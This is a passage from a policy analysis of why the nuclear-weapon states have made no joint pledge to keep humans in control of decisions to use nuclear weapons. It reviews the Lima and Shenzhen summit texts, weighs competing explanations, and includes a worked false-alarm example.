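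Chatham House's account of the drafting describes the five removing mild requests for transparency and accountability. This is weak evidence of how they would have treated a sentence on human control. The requests would have obliged them to tell other states more about their arsenals, while a sentence on human control could have repeated what they had already published. It might still have met resistance, because states without nuclear weapons would probably have wanted stronger wording than the nuclear powers could agree on. The conference adopted nothing, so the drafts lapsed, along with any wording on human control they contained.

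### What was under discussion before Shenzhen

The next attempt took place outside the NPT and did not include Britain or France. In the second week of November 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the United States, China and Russia were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command as they prepared for a possible meeting of their leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. News sites in several countries repeated the story but differed on the prospect of an agreement. According to *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business daily Kommersant, the talks aimed to conclude an agreement on controlling the use of AI in the nuclear sphere. *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, from the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, reported only that the talks might lead to an agreement.

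The second version also includes more from the Hong Kong newspaper's source, who said negotiators were concentrating on areas where the three could reach consensus, such as the role of AI in nuclear command and control. According to the source, working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. The source thought China saw progress on nuclear matters as a way to steady its relations with the United States.

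*China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, published by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, described the subject more exactly. It said the three were considering rules to prevent automated decision-making on the use of nuclear weapons, which is close to the Lima sentence. It also said Russia was warier than the other two because formal restrictions on its command systems could limit its military freedom. All of these articles rely on one newspaper and its unnamed sources, so their number does not strengthen the evidence for the story.

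Officials confirmed little. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said a broad range of issues was possible, and China's foreign ministry said only that the three governments were in contact about a meeting. Kommersant reported one disagreement. Peskov said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament, but China opposed having it on the agenda. AI in nuclear command may have appealed to the negotiators partly because of this disagreement, since they could discuss it without counting warheads.

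### What the Shenzhen declaration contains

Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in this format. They issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua, China's state news agency, published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the first point, they committed to reforming the United Nations. The second concerns the supply of refined petroleum products, and the third the immunity of state officials from the International Criminal Court and similar bodies.

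In the fourth point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, automation, command systems or human control.

The omission does not come from translation or one government's editing. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published versions that differed mainly in the order of the leaders' and countries' names.

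At the summit, the three countries agreed to the sentence from 1985, which all three countries' leaders had already endorsed in January 2022. Some accounts make the result sound larger. The headline of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) refers to calls for fewer nuclear weapons. Before the meeting, Trump spoke of reducing their number and Xi of adhering to the NPT, but the declaration includes neither point. Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters the day after the summit that the three countries had "formally agreed that nuclear conflict must never be allowed to happen".

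The Shenzhen declaration is further from a pledge on human control than the 2022 statement was. In 2022 the five leaders promised to strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. The three leaders at Shenzhen did not repeat this promise, or mention de-targeting or their duty to negotiate on disarmament. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (*Newsweek*), Croucher (2026) judged that the whole agreement would fit on an index card, and that the card probably belonged in the trash. He noted that Putin and Trump had both raised Ukraine at the meeting but that the declaration did not mention it.

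His verdict is a little harsh on the fourth point, because the promise of a dialogue is new at this level, and officials sent by three presidents might have more freedom than the delegates to the P5 process. The leaders did not name a date, venue, subjects or rank of participants. Chinese commentators were already setting limits on the dialogue. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, included the view that three-way nuclear negotiations were neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal remained so much smaller than the other two.

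### Was the earlier report wrong?

The declaration fits the newspaper's story, except that it omits AI in nuclear command, supposedly the main focus. The newspaper reported that Ukraine and North Korea had largely dropped off the agenda, and the declaration mentions neither. It also reported that the three were discussing a joint statement against nuclear war, which they went on to issue. Fakti.bg also reported that they were looking for common ground in global governance, which fits the declaration's points on the United Nations and the international courts.

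The source was right about the rest and so probably knew what the negotiators were discussing. The three governments therefore more likely than not discussed AI in nuclear command that autumn but left it out of the text. However, a statement against nuclear war was easy to predict, and the source may have exaggerated how far the AI item had progressed. The same newspaper's story before the 2023 Woodside meeting also named a subject that the leaders left out of that week's result, and a version of it appeared a year later in Lima.

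If the three did discuss it, none of their governments has explained why it was dropped. One possible reason is the warier Russian position that Fakti.bg described, though that account relies on the same thin sourcing.

### The Trump–Xi understanding

Trump and Xi also met separately that day, and the American account of their meeting does include AI. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and listed the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

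Within a few sentences, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning. He said that humans are always involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". The first description covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. The first also has the machine making the decision with a person involved in some way, which could describe a human on the loop.

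He did not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is a major military operation on any reading, so the agreement would cover it by implication, but only loosely. In Lima the two presidents spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas under Bessent's wording a technician who starts the computer might count as a human being involved. Bessent's quoted words do not go as far as the summary by the British technology site TechRadar, which described the agreement as keeping humans "in the loop".

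China's published account of the same meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This applies to all AI, so it is broader than anything Bessent described, but it is Xi's statement of what should happen. The account doesn't mention military operations or nuclear weapons in connection with the remark.

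The Chinese summary lists human control of AI among Xi's own remarks, separately from the points the two sides agreed on, such as drawing up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Bessent may have treated informal assent by both presidents as a deal, or the Chinese side may have preferred to keep a military understanding out of its summary. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not confirm each other as the two summaries from Lima did.

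| Occasion | Who made the statement | What people control | Nuclear weapons mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi meeting, Lima, 2024 | Both governments, in matching words | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Three-way declaration, Shenzhen, 2026 | Three presidents jointly | Nothing stated | Yes, but not with AI or human control |
| Trump–Xi meeting, American account | Bessent, in an interview | "Major military actions" that use AI | No |
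| Trump–Xi meeting, Chinese account | Xi, in his own remarks | All AI | No |

By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An obvious place to work it out would be the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed in September, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Global Times reported that Trump spoke of the two countries working together on safeguards at his press conference on 20 November. He also portrayed them as the only leading players in the field and said, "Whoever wins SI wins".

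### The two absent governments

Britain and France were not at Shenzhen, so nothing agreed there could have been a pledge by all five. They also needed the least persuading, given what they had promised in 2022. If the three leaders had put even the Lima sentence into their declaration, each of the five would have been party to a shared text on human control, either the 2022 one or the Shenzhen one, and the United States to both. Britain and France could then have endorsed the Shenzhen wording without changing any policy.

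Their absence also created a political problem. In the declaration, the three leaders described themselves as permanent members of the Security Council and committed to reforming the United Nations, although the other two permanent members were not there. The Straits Times reported that the meeting had unnerved smaller countries, which feared that the three wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence. British and French officials might hesitate to later sign a text that came out of such a meeting, even if they agreed with it.

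France had taken the chair of the P5 process two months earlier and could have proposed human control to the group, but it has not announced any such proposal. In December the parties to the nuclear ban treaty, which none of the five has joined, issued their own call on AI and nuclear weapons.

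## Why has no joint pledge emerged?

None of the five governments seems to have publicly explained why there is no joint pledge, and outsiders don't know whether any of them ever formally proposed one. Former officials and analysts have suggested several reasons. The five may disagree about what human control means, or the war in Ukraine may have made a joint text with Russia unacceptable to the others. Russia and China may dislike signing up to Western wording, the forum may be too weak to produce any agreement, and military secrecy may make agreement harder. Or the governments may see little point in repeating jointly what each has already said.

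Any of these explanations can account for a single failure, but it is harder to find one that fits all five occasions when the subject could have come up: the leaders' statement of January 2022, the three Western states' paper that August, the Lima meeting of 2024, the 2026 NPT conference and the Shenzhen summit. The August paper and the Lima sentence were partial successes. They matter as much as the three silences, because any obstacle that should have prevented the Lima sentence must be smaller than it looks.

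### Disagreement about what control means

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) compares the five countries' views on putting AI into these systems. It draws on surveys of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, and on a workshop where experts from all five countries worked through two invented crises. In both, the players believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command systems or was using AI-enhanced tools.

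She concluded that all five states reject fully automating nuclear decisions but interpret "humans in the loop" differently. At the time, Chinese documents did not specify what part AI might play in nuclear weapons systems, although scholars and some military officers expected people to keep the final say. She found Russia even less transparent. The US State Department's arms-control bureau paid for the project, and the participants were not speaking for their governments. But later events support her main finding, since every declaration the five have made is compatible with a person making the decision.

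Saltini also thinks that doctrine affects what each state wants from AI. A state that promises to fire only in retaliation would mainly need to detect an attack and make sure its weapons survive. States that may fire first might care more about software that helps a leader choose quickly. She infers this from published doctrines and does not claim to know of actual plans.

The five may also disagree about which danger to address. According to Saltini, China wants the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from using AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic forces. Chinese analysts fear that such systems could find and destroy China's weapons before it could retaliate. The United States is interested in using AI to identify and track targets. A promise of human control would not remove China's concern, because a president could still personally order such a strike after long reflection.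 Beijing may therefore see the Western commitment as addressing the less serious of the two dangers.

Disagreement on substance explains why a joint pledge would be narrow, but not why there is none. Only the three Western states signed the broad wording of 2022, which also covers the steps around the decision to use nuclear weapons. China accepted the narrow wording of 2024, which says only that a person makes the decision. All five could then have adopted the narrow wording, but they did not do so at the 2026 conference, and the three at Shenzhen did not use it either.

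Diplomats can also agree on words that they interpret differently. Stanford researcher Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the promises to keep a person "in the loop" leave unclear whether the loop includes assessing early-warning data. Lin finds similar vagueness in the American political declaration on military AI, which uses words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" and lets each state decide what they mean. More than fifty states endorsed that declaration. The five could have agreed on a similarly vague sentence despite their differences, if they had wanted to.

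### The war in Ukraine

Sahil Shah's European Leadership Network commentary describes a "major rupture" among the five over Ukraine, which has deepened since. The three Western states' refusal to do business as usual with Russia is the best-documented reason new subjects have stayed off the agenda. Taking up AI would probably have meant a new working group, technical experts and perhaps more senior officials, and each would have suggested that relations were returning to normal. Shah says Britain was cautious about such steps, and Britain chaired the process in the months before the 2026 conference, when the five would usually prepare a joint statement.

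French policy seems to have been slightly different. In the French chapter of Dall'Arche and colleagues' collection, Emmanuelle Maitre, a researcher at a Paris think tank, writes that preserving dialogue among the five remains a priority for France but must not stop it from criticising others' behaviour. France could therefore keep talking to Russia, but a joint pledge would have been more awkward, because France would have been vouching, alongside Russia, for the careful control of weapons that Russia was using to threaten others.

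Britain, France and the United States did not stay united for long in their reluctance to work with Moscow. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025), in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, report that 48 states condemned Russia's "irresponsible and threatening nuclear rhetoric" at a preparatory meeting in spring 2025, and that the United States did not join them. The Trump administration said instead that it was ready to talk to Russia and China about "denuclearization". By then Britain and France were probably more reluctant than the United States.

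The war in Ukraine cannot explain why the five leaders left human control out of their January 2022 statement, which they issued seven weeks before the invasion. It is a much better explanation for why the three Western states wrote a text without Russia that August. The US-Chinese statement in Lima in November 2024 shows that a serious quarrel need not prevent agreement on human control, since Beijing had halted arms-control talks with Washington over Taiwan only four months earlier. But Russia was not involved, so Lima does not show whether the war has prevented a joint pledge.

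Shenzhen is the hardest case for this explanation, because Trump joined Putin there in a declaration that did not mention the war. Croucher compares it unfavourably with the 1987 summit statement, in which Reagan and Gorbachev at least mentioned Afghanistan. If the three presidents could set Ukraine aside to repeat a sentence on nuclear war, they could have done the same for a sentence on human control.

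An older precedent also suggests that a war need not stop nuclear diplomacy. Chatham House notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus at the 1985 review conference, when their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. Soviet troops were then fighting in Afghanistan, but the comparison is imperfect because Moscow was not using nuclear threats to protect that invasion. The present war probably remains an obstacle for Britain and France, whose agreement a joint pledge would need.

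### Western wording and other priorities

The August 2022 paper called its contents "responsible practices", which implied that a state that did not follow them was irresponsible. Neither Russia nor China has said publicly that this is why it did not join, but both have explained what they dislike about Western ideas of risk reduction.

In Dall'Arche and colleagues' chapter on Russia, Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, quotes an advance version of Russia's 2026 national report, in which Russia warned that "mechanical enhancement of transparency is not an unquestionable means of reducing strategic risks" and that a careless policy could have the opposite effect. Russia also insisted that disarmament "cannot be separated from a broader political-military and strategic context". Sokov thinks this helps explain why Russia has been reluctant to go deeper in the five states' talks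 on risk. He finds that Moscow strongly favours direct communication lines and advance notice of missile launches but offers little beyond that.

These passages are about transparency and disarmament, so they are only indirect evidence on human control. A government that sees Western proposals as attempts to expose its forces may well be suspicious of the next one. Russia's objection to undefined terms in international agreements also suggests it would be wary of a joint pledge. But Russia then published its own promise of "decisive human involvement", so it objects at most to how others word the idea.

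Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai sets out the Chinese position in the same collection. He writes that risk-reduction measures are "not a panacea", because the main sources of risk are the policies of certain nuclear-weapon states, especially "their readiness to contemplate nuclear war and their pursuit of nuclear superiority". On this view, a pledge of human control would leave the main sources of risk in place, while a no-first-use pledge would address them.

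### China's proposal to the five

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1994 it gave the other four P5 states a draft treaty under which none of the five would use them first against another. China and Russia made that promise to each other the same year, but the three Western states did not join them. China returned to the idea in 2024 and, according to Jiang, submitted a new draft treaty to the NPT parties in 2025. Its disarmament ambassador has also offered to discuss the draft's substance within the P5 process, including how to define the terms and verify compliance.

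Unlike China, the other four reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. The United States does so partly because it has promised to defend allies that might otherwise lose a conventional war. Several governments also doubt China's promise not to use them first. Saltini reports warnings that China may be moving to a launch-on-warning posture, which would not match its supposed practice of storing warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. Jiang calls this scepticism a pretext for avoiding the discussion, though governments could sincerely hold these doubts and also find them convenient.

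Jiang adds that a treaty would make nuclear command simpler and accidental use less likely. This is plausible, because a state that has given up striking first no longer needs procedures for doing so quickly. But a treaty would not remove the danger of a false alarm, which could lead a leader to fire in the mistaken belief that the other side had struck first. The Chinese and Western promises therefore cover different dangers, and a government could make both.

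China's effort to promote its proposed no-first-use treaty probably took attention away from human control. Jiang suggests that if the other states keep refusing to discuss the treaty, Beijing could take it to the UN General Assembly, where he expects broad support from states without nuclear weapons. In the P5 process, China could have offered to accept a joint sentence on human control in return for serious talks on no first use. None of the five states has described such an offer.

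China does not seem to object to the pledge in principle, since it agreed to the Lima sentence and repeated it in its 2026 national report. Jiang even lists political statements, whether by one state, two or all five, among the most urgent steps for the five to take. Still, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council staff, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States worked for "a couple of years" to persuade Beijing. He calls the result a win because the same sentence appeared in two summaries of a meeting, but would not call it an agreement. He misremembers the order of events, placing the British and French commitments of 2022 after the American review rather than before it.

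Western authorship is also a poor explanation for the other omissions. Russia says it initiated the January 2022 statement, and China could have offered its own wording when it hosted the Shenzhen summit. Jiang gives another reason why Beijing might not want the subject in NPT meetings. He notes that AI, like outer space and cyberspace, falls outside the treaty's scope, though he thinks it profoundly affects nuclear risk. Chinese officials have not been consistent on this. The day after the leaders' statement came out, Fu Cong asked the five to discuss AI.

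### A forum that waits for instructions

Thomas Countryman suggested in March 2026 that the five should at least restate the Geneva sentence before the review conference. But in Dall'Arche and colleagues' chapter on the United States, he says his experience in 2021 makes him doubt that they could do even that. He expects each government to insist on explanatory text that would weaken the sentence.

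The five agreed at the end of 2021 to repeat the 1985 Geneva sentence that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but it came with about 300 words of other commitments. A sentence on human control would probably attract more additions. Russia might want its own terms in place of the Western ones, and China might want a reference to no first use. The three Western states might not want to sign anything weaker than they promised in 2022. All five would have to accept every addition, and the easiest course would be to drop the subject.

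Countryman also blames a lack of ambition, especially in Washington. He faults both China and Britain for how they ran the process when they chaired it. He expected the American delegation to the 2026 conference to be the lowest-ranking and least experienced in the treaty's history. When members of Congress asked a senior State Department official that March whether the administration had sought direct talks with Russia or China, the official said only that it planned to work through the P5 process. Countryman saw no specific proposal behind this. He served under Barack Obama and is a severe critic of the present administration, but he also complains that China treats the P5 process as a substitute for direct talks with the United States. If he is right, Washington and Beijing both presented the forum as the place for serious discussion but brought nothing to discuss.

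Officials had no mandate, so they could hardly have produced a pledge at the 2026 conference. This would also explain why the earlier texts came from outside the P5 process, with the three Western states writing theirs alone and Biden and Xi agreeing on theirs at a summit. But P5 officials prepared the leaders' statement of January 2022, so the five states can use the forum when their leaders want a text. The presidents at Shenzhen had the authority that P5 delegates lack and needed only three signatures, yet they did not mention human control.

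The 2026 conference also showed that the five can act together, without new machinery, when they share an interest. According to Chatham House, they forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. Chatham House links the failures to a wider change in which powerful states come to think that bilateral pressure serves them better than collective bodies do. If so, the P5 process is weak largely because of what its members want, and better procedures would not produce a pledge.

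### Secrecy and the problem of checking

Lin doubts that nuclear powers can reach worthwhile agreements limiting AI in this field. In past arms control, he argues, one side could usually see what the treaty limited, because satellites could watch silos and submarines being built or observe missile tests. Work on AI goes on indoors. Even inspectors inside the building could not tell what a computer was doing without reading the code actually running on it, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A government that signed one might also give up useful technology while its rival kept it.

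American officials have further reasons to avoid detail. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, says in the ChinaTalk discussion that AI has to be "throughout" the American nuclear command system and will greatly help early warning. He calls the demand to keep AI out of the system "profoundly wrong" and wants only the decision itself reserved for the president. Vaddi adds that each country closely guards how it is bringing AI into its armed forces. A broad joint pledge would invite questions about that.

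France's reluctance is partly cultural. Saltini found that the French debate on nuclear deterrence is traditionally conservative, so people may see discussing AI as a departure from the established balance. Russia might value uncertainty because an enemy who suspects that retaliation would be automatic may be less tempted to try killing the leadership first. That would be a reason to say little about Perimeter, though nobody in Moscow has given it as a reason for avoiding a joint pledge.

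The difficulty of verification explains why nobody is negotiating a treaty, but not why the five have made no joint political statement. In January 2022 their leaders repeated that their weapons are not targeted at any country, which outsiders cannot verify either. China's proposed no-first-use treaty would rest on similar trust. Each of the five has also published some kind of promise about human control without offering to let anyone check it. Lin himself calls such declarations useful, though he thinks they do not go far enough.

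Secrecy explains the wording of the Biden–Xi statement in Lima better than it explains the absence of a joint pledge. The two leaders promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the step about which their governments had least to hide. A joint pledge by all five states that covered only this decision would reveal just as little, so secrecy would not have ruled one out.

### Little to gain

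In mid-2021 McGuire, then working at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers people from the Defense Department responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" The promise got into the 2022 posture review, he says, almost because they had more important things to argue about. Vaddi recalls a similar mood among nuclear specialists, who were worried about delayed weapons programmes and growing rival arsenals and did not see why they needed to discuss AI as well.

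This is one official's memory of one department, but it helps explain why the five states' January 2022 statement did not mention human control. The US national commission on AI had recommended a pledge in March 2021, and the five were drafting their statement by the end of that year. At that point the idea was strange even to many officials in the US government, which later promoted it most. The leaders may have left out human control simply because nobody suggested it.

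A joint pledge also seems to offer little to people who think the danger is imaginary. Lin writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" to let a computer decide to launch. A government gains little credit for promising not to do something it never planned to do, and less for repeating the promise jointly with others. A joint pledge might even be a disadvantage, because other states could then ask all five to explain how they keep it. British and French officials had worried about that kind of pressure when they resisted the Geneva sentence.

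Governments do sometimes repeat earlier statements, however. The three presidents at Shenzhen restated the 1985 Geneva sentence in a meeting that lasted roughly 70 minutes, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. They did not need to draft anything, because leaders of all three countries had approved the sentence before. They had no shared sentence on human control. The United States and China had the Lima sentence and Russia had its own formula, so a common version would have required negotiation. The small reward may be enough to explain why nobody negotiated one.

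### Washington changes its mind about AI agreements

The Biden administration was the main promoter of the pledge, and in 2024 an American official publicly asked China to promise human control. By 2026 the American attitude to international texts on AI had changed. At the White House that September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same contrast on the day of the Shenzhen declaration.

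Trump dislikes global AI rules, but his administration's national report makes clear that it does not reject human control of nuclear weapons. Its distrust of international AI agreements may still make it slow to include AI in a declaration with its rivals China and Russia, even if it accepts the wording of the pledge.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seems to have regarded AI and nuclear weapons as separate subjects. In News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he mentions a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons separately from the understanding on AI. Reuters reported that he also told CNBC the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. In practice the subjects were hard to keep apart. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*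 (2026) noted with disapproval that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit.

China and the United States both wanted the meeting to go well. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, and *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times reported striking warmth between the two presidents. Negotiators may have preferred to leave AI to the two governments that lead the field and keep it out of a declaration with Putin. That would fit with both the bilateral understanding and the lack of any mention of AI in the declaration, but none of the three governments has confirmed it.

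### Which explanations survive

The table compares each explanation with the five occasions. "Fits" means that the outcome is what one would expect if the explanation were true. A fit does not show that the explanation was the cause.

| Explanation | January 2022 | August 2022 | Lima, 2024 | NPT conference, 2026 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on substance | Poor fit: a line on the decision alone looked possible | Fits: only three accept broad wording | Fits: China accepts narrow wording | Poor fit: narrow wording was available | Poor fit: narrow wording was available |
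| War in Ukraine | Fails: before the invasion | Fits: a text without Russia | No test: Russia absent | Partly fits: British caution | Fails: Putin joined the declaration |
| Resistance to Western wording | Fails: Russia claims the initiative | Fits: Russia and China stay out | Fails as a Chinese objection of principle | Partly fits: both prefer their own words | Poor fit: China was the host |
| Weak forum | Fails: its officials prepared the text | Fits: three states act alone | Fits: two leaders act outside it | Fits: no joint statement at all | Fails: the presidents did not need it |
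| Secrecy and lack of verification | Fails: the five repeat an uncheckable promise | Poor fit: three make a broad promise | Fits: the decision only | Poor fit: all five had published promises | Possible: unconfirmed reports of Russian wariness |
| Little to gain | Fits: the idea was new | Poor fit: three restate existing policy | Partly fits: long American effort needed | Fits: each had its own text | Partly fits: they restate a different sentence |

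No explanation fits every occasion. The 2026 conference is the least informative, because relations were so bad that the five would probably have issued no joint statement whatever they thought about human control. Sokov predicted this a few days before the conference opened. Lima and Shenzhen are more informative because leaders with full authority were deciding what to put in writing.

Differences over wording and concerns about secrecy may help explain why there is no joint pledge. Russia and China prefer their own wording, and secrecy makes all five governments more comfortable with a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons than with one about the systems behind it. But China does not reject human control of nuclear use as a Western idea, since it has agreed to the words and repeated them, and the five do not refuse every promise that cannot be verified.

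The remaining explanations are strongest together, and their importance has changed over time. In 2021 too few officials cared about the subject for anyone to fight over it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the three Western states already had a text and did not want to draft a new one with Moscow, so the Biden administration approached China separately and secured its agreement to the narrowest part. By 2026 every government had its own declaration, and none was pressing hard for a common one. Britain was cautious about Russia, and China was promoting a different treaty. The United States wanted five-way arms control but had not said how it would work. Because the forum works by consensus, the subject could then easily stall.

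Much of this account is inference. It is based on the assumption that the five mostly did not ask each other for a pledge, because the public evidence of indifference and caution is much stronger than the evidence of a refusal. If one delegation proposed a pledge in Dubai or New York and another blocked it, disagreement and secrecy would deserve more weight than they get here. Sokov's remarks about Russian reluctance rest on what he calls "available information" about the talks, and he does not say whether that information covers AI.

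The reason no pledge emerged matters most in the case of Shenzhen. If negotiators there did discuss AI in nuclear command, the Russians may have refused to accept limits on their systems, or the Americans may have decided that their understanding with Xi was enough. The presidents may also have run short of time, since lunch with Xi kept Putin waiting for the three-way meeting. A Russian refusal would suggest that the obstacle is a disagreement over how much to automate. If Washington dropped the subject, a future administration could raise it again without any country having to change its policy on launching nuclear weapons.

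## What would a joint pledge have to say, and how could the five adopt one?

Even if nobody has seriously pressed the five for a joint pledge, they could still adopt one. Its value would depend on its wording, for which they have two models. A minimal pledge, like the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, promises that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A wider pledge, like the one the three Western states made in August 2022, promises that people also control the steps that inform and carry out that decision. The minimal version is much easier to agree on, but it leaves out the warning stage, where a machine's mistake is most likely to matter.

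### Drafting the minimal pledge

All five could probably sign a minimal pledge without changing any of their procedures. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) suggested extending the Lima understanding to every nuclear-armed state. She wanted leaders to make the promise separately if a joint statement proved too difficult, and the five have since done roughly that.

Even a one-sentence pledge could be disputed. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* quotes, in English, the Chinese summary of the Lima meeting, where the presidents stress "human control, instead of AI, over the decision". The American summary does not include "instead of AI". A government could read the Chinese wording as a promise about AI alone, which would not cover a "dead hand" system that follows fixed rules. The five could avoid this by promising that a person will decide, without mentioning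 technology.

The five would also have to settle whether an instruction given in advance counts as a decision. If the pledge required a person to act at the time of use, it would allow the British letters to submarine commanders and a crewed version of Perimeter. It would rule out only an uncrewed version, so Britain and Russia could both accept it if Russia's system has a crew, as most accounts say.

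Third, the pledge would have to say how long it lasts. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, quote a December 2024 interview in which Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because engineers had not yet fully studied the technology. He may not have meant to suggest that this would change, but a pledge that depended on the state of the technology would lapse once somebody judged the technology ready.

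States without nuclear weapons have a different worry. Su and colleagues report that the United States dropped the nuclear sentence from its political declaration on military AI because officials from some of these states privately objected to it. They feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The five could address this fear without giving up much by copying the disarmament clause in the Seoul text.

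### A false alarm, worked through

A calculation shows what the minimal pledge leaves out. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a nuclear attack on any one day is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any warning of a rare event.

Over a million such days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. On the other 999,900 days it would give about 1,000 false alarms. So only 9 per cent of the roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

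A system that detects 99 per cent of attacks will still produce more false alarms than real ones if it has even a small error rate on days without an attack, because those days are so much more common. Most people who hear the 99 per cent figure will assume that the alarms are almost always right, because they confuse the chance that an attack sets off the alarm with the much lower chance that an alarm means an attack.

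A leader who trusts this system and orders a strike makes the decision personally and keeps the minimal pledge. But in about 91 of 100 such cases, the leader would have started a nuclear war by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day crisis would be about 3 per cent.

Real leaders would hesitate, and officers screen alarms before they reach a president. But people often defer to computers, a tendency known as automation bias, and it probably gets worse under time pressure. Messmer cites the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although human operators were in the loop.

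The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below differs from the example in only one assumption.

| What changes | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| An officer reviews the alarm but approves 90% of false ones | 10% |
| An officer reviews the alarm and approves only 10% of false ones | 50% |
| A second, fully independent system of the same quality also gives an alarm | 99% |
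| The system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000 | 91% |
| The chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100 | 91% |

(Both officers approve 99 per cent of real alarms.)

The first officer is a human in the loop but contributes almost nothing. Both this officer and the careful one would satisfy a promise of "human involvement", even though the careful one makes the alarm five times as believable.

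An independent second source helps most, provided it doesn't rely on the same data as the first. Lin describes a false alarm in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so he thinks an AI program combining those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. A second program reading the same tape would have given the same result. In 1979 officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack.

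The row on false alarms gives a reason to use AI in warning systems. If machine learning could cut false alarms to a hundredth of their number, a warning would deserve far more trust than in the original example. Nobody could be confident of such a low rate, because the program would have trained on simulated attacks. But the possible improvement is still a reason against any pledge to keep AI out of warning systems altogether.

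The last row shows why the leader's own judgement matters. The same alarm is probably false on a quiet day and probably true on a very dangerous one, so the leader has to estimate how dangerous the day is, using intelligence reports, diplomats and news. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems will affect nuclear decisions even if a government keeps it out of the nuclear command system, and that leaders may not know this is happening. AI could then distort both the alarm and the information the leader uses to judge it.

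### What a wider pledge should add

Lin thinks the existing promises are too vague about people's roles. He imagines a chain of command in which machines handle every step from satellite data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. This would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, although the leader would know only what the machines had reported. He prefers phrases like "meaningful human control", which at least make governments ask what the person is supposed to do.

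The three Western states tried to cover this with the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision. The phrase is difficult to apply because there are so many actions. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. No government will list them all in public, and each can decide privately which are "critical". A wider pledge would probably work better if it named a few functions and specified what a person must be able to do in each.

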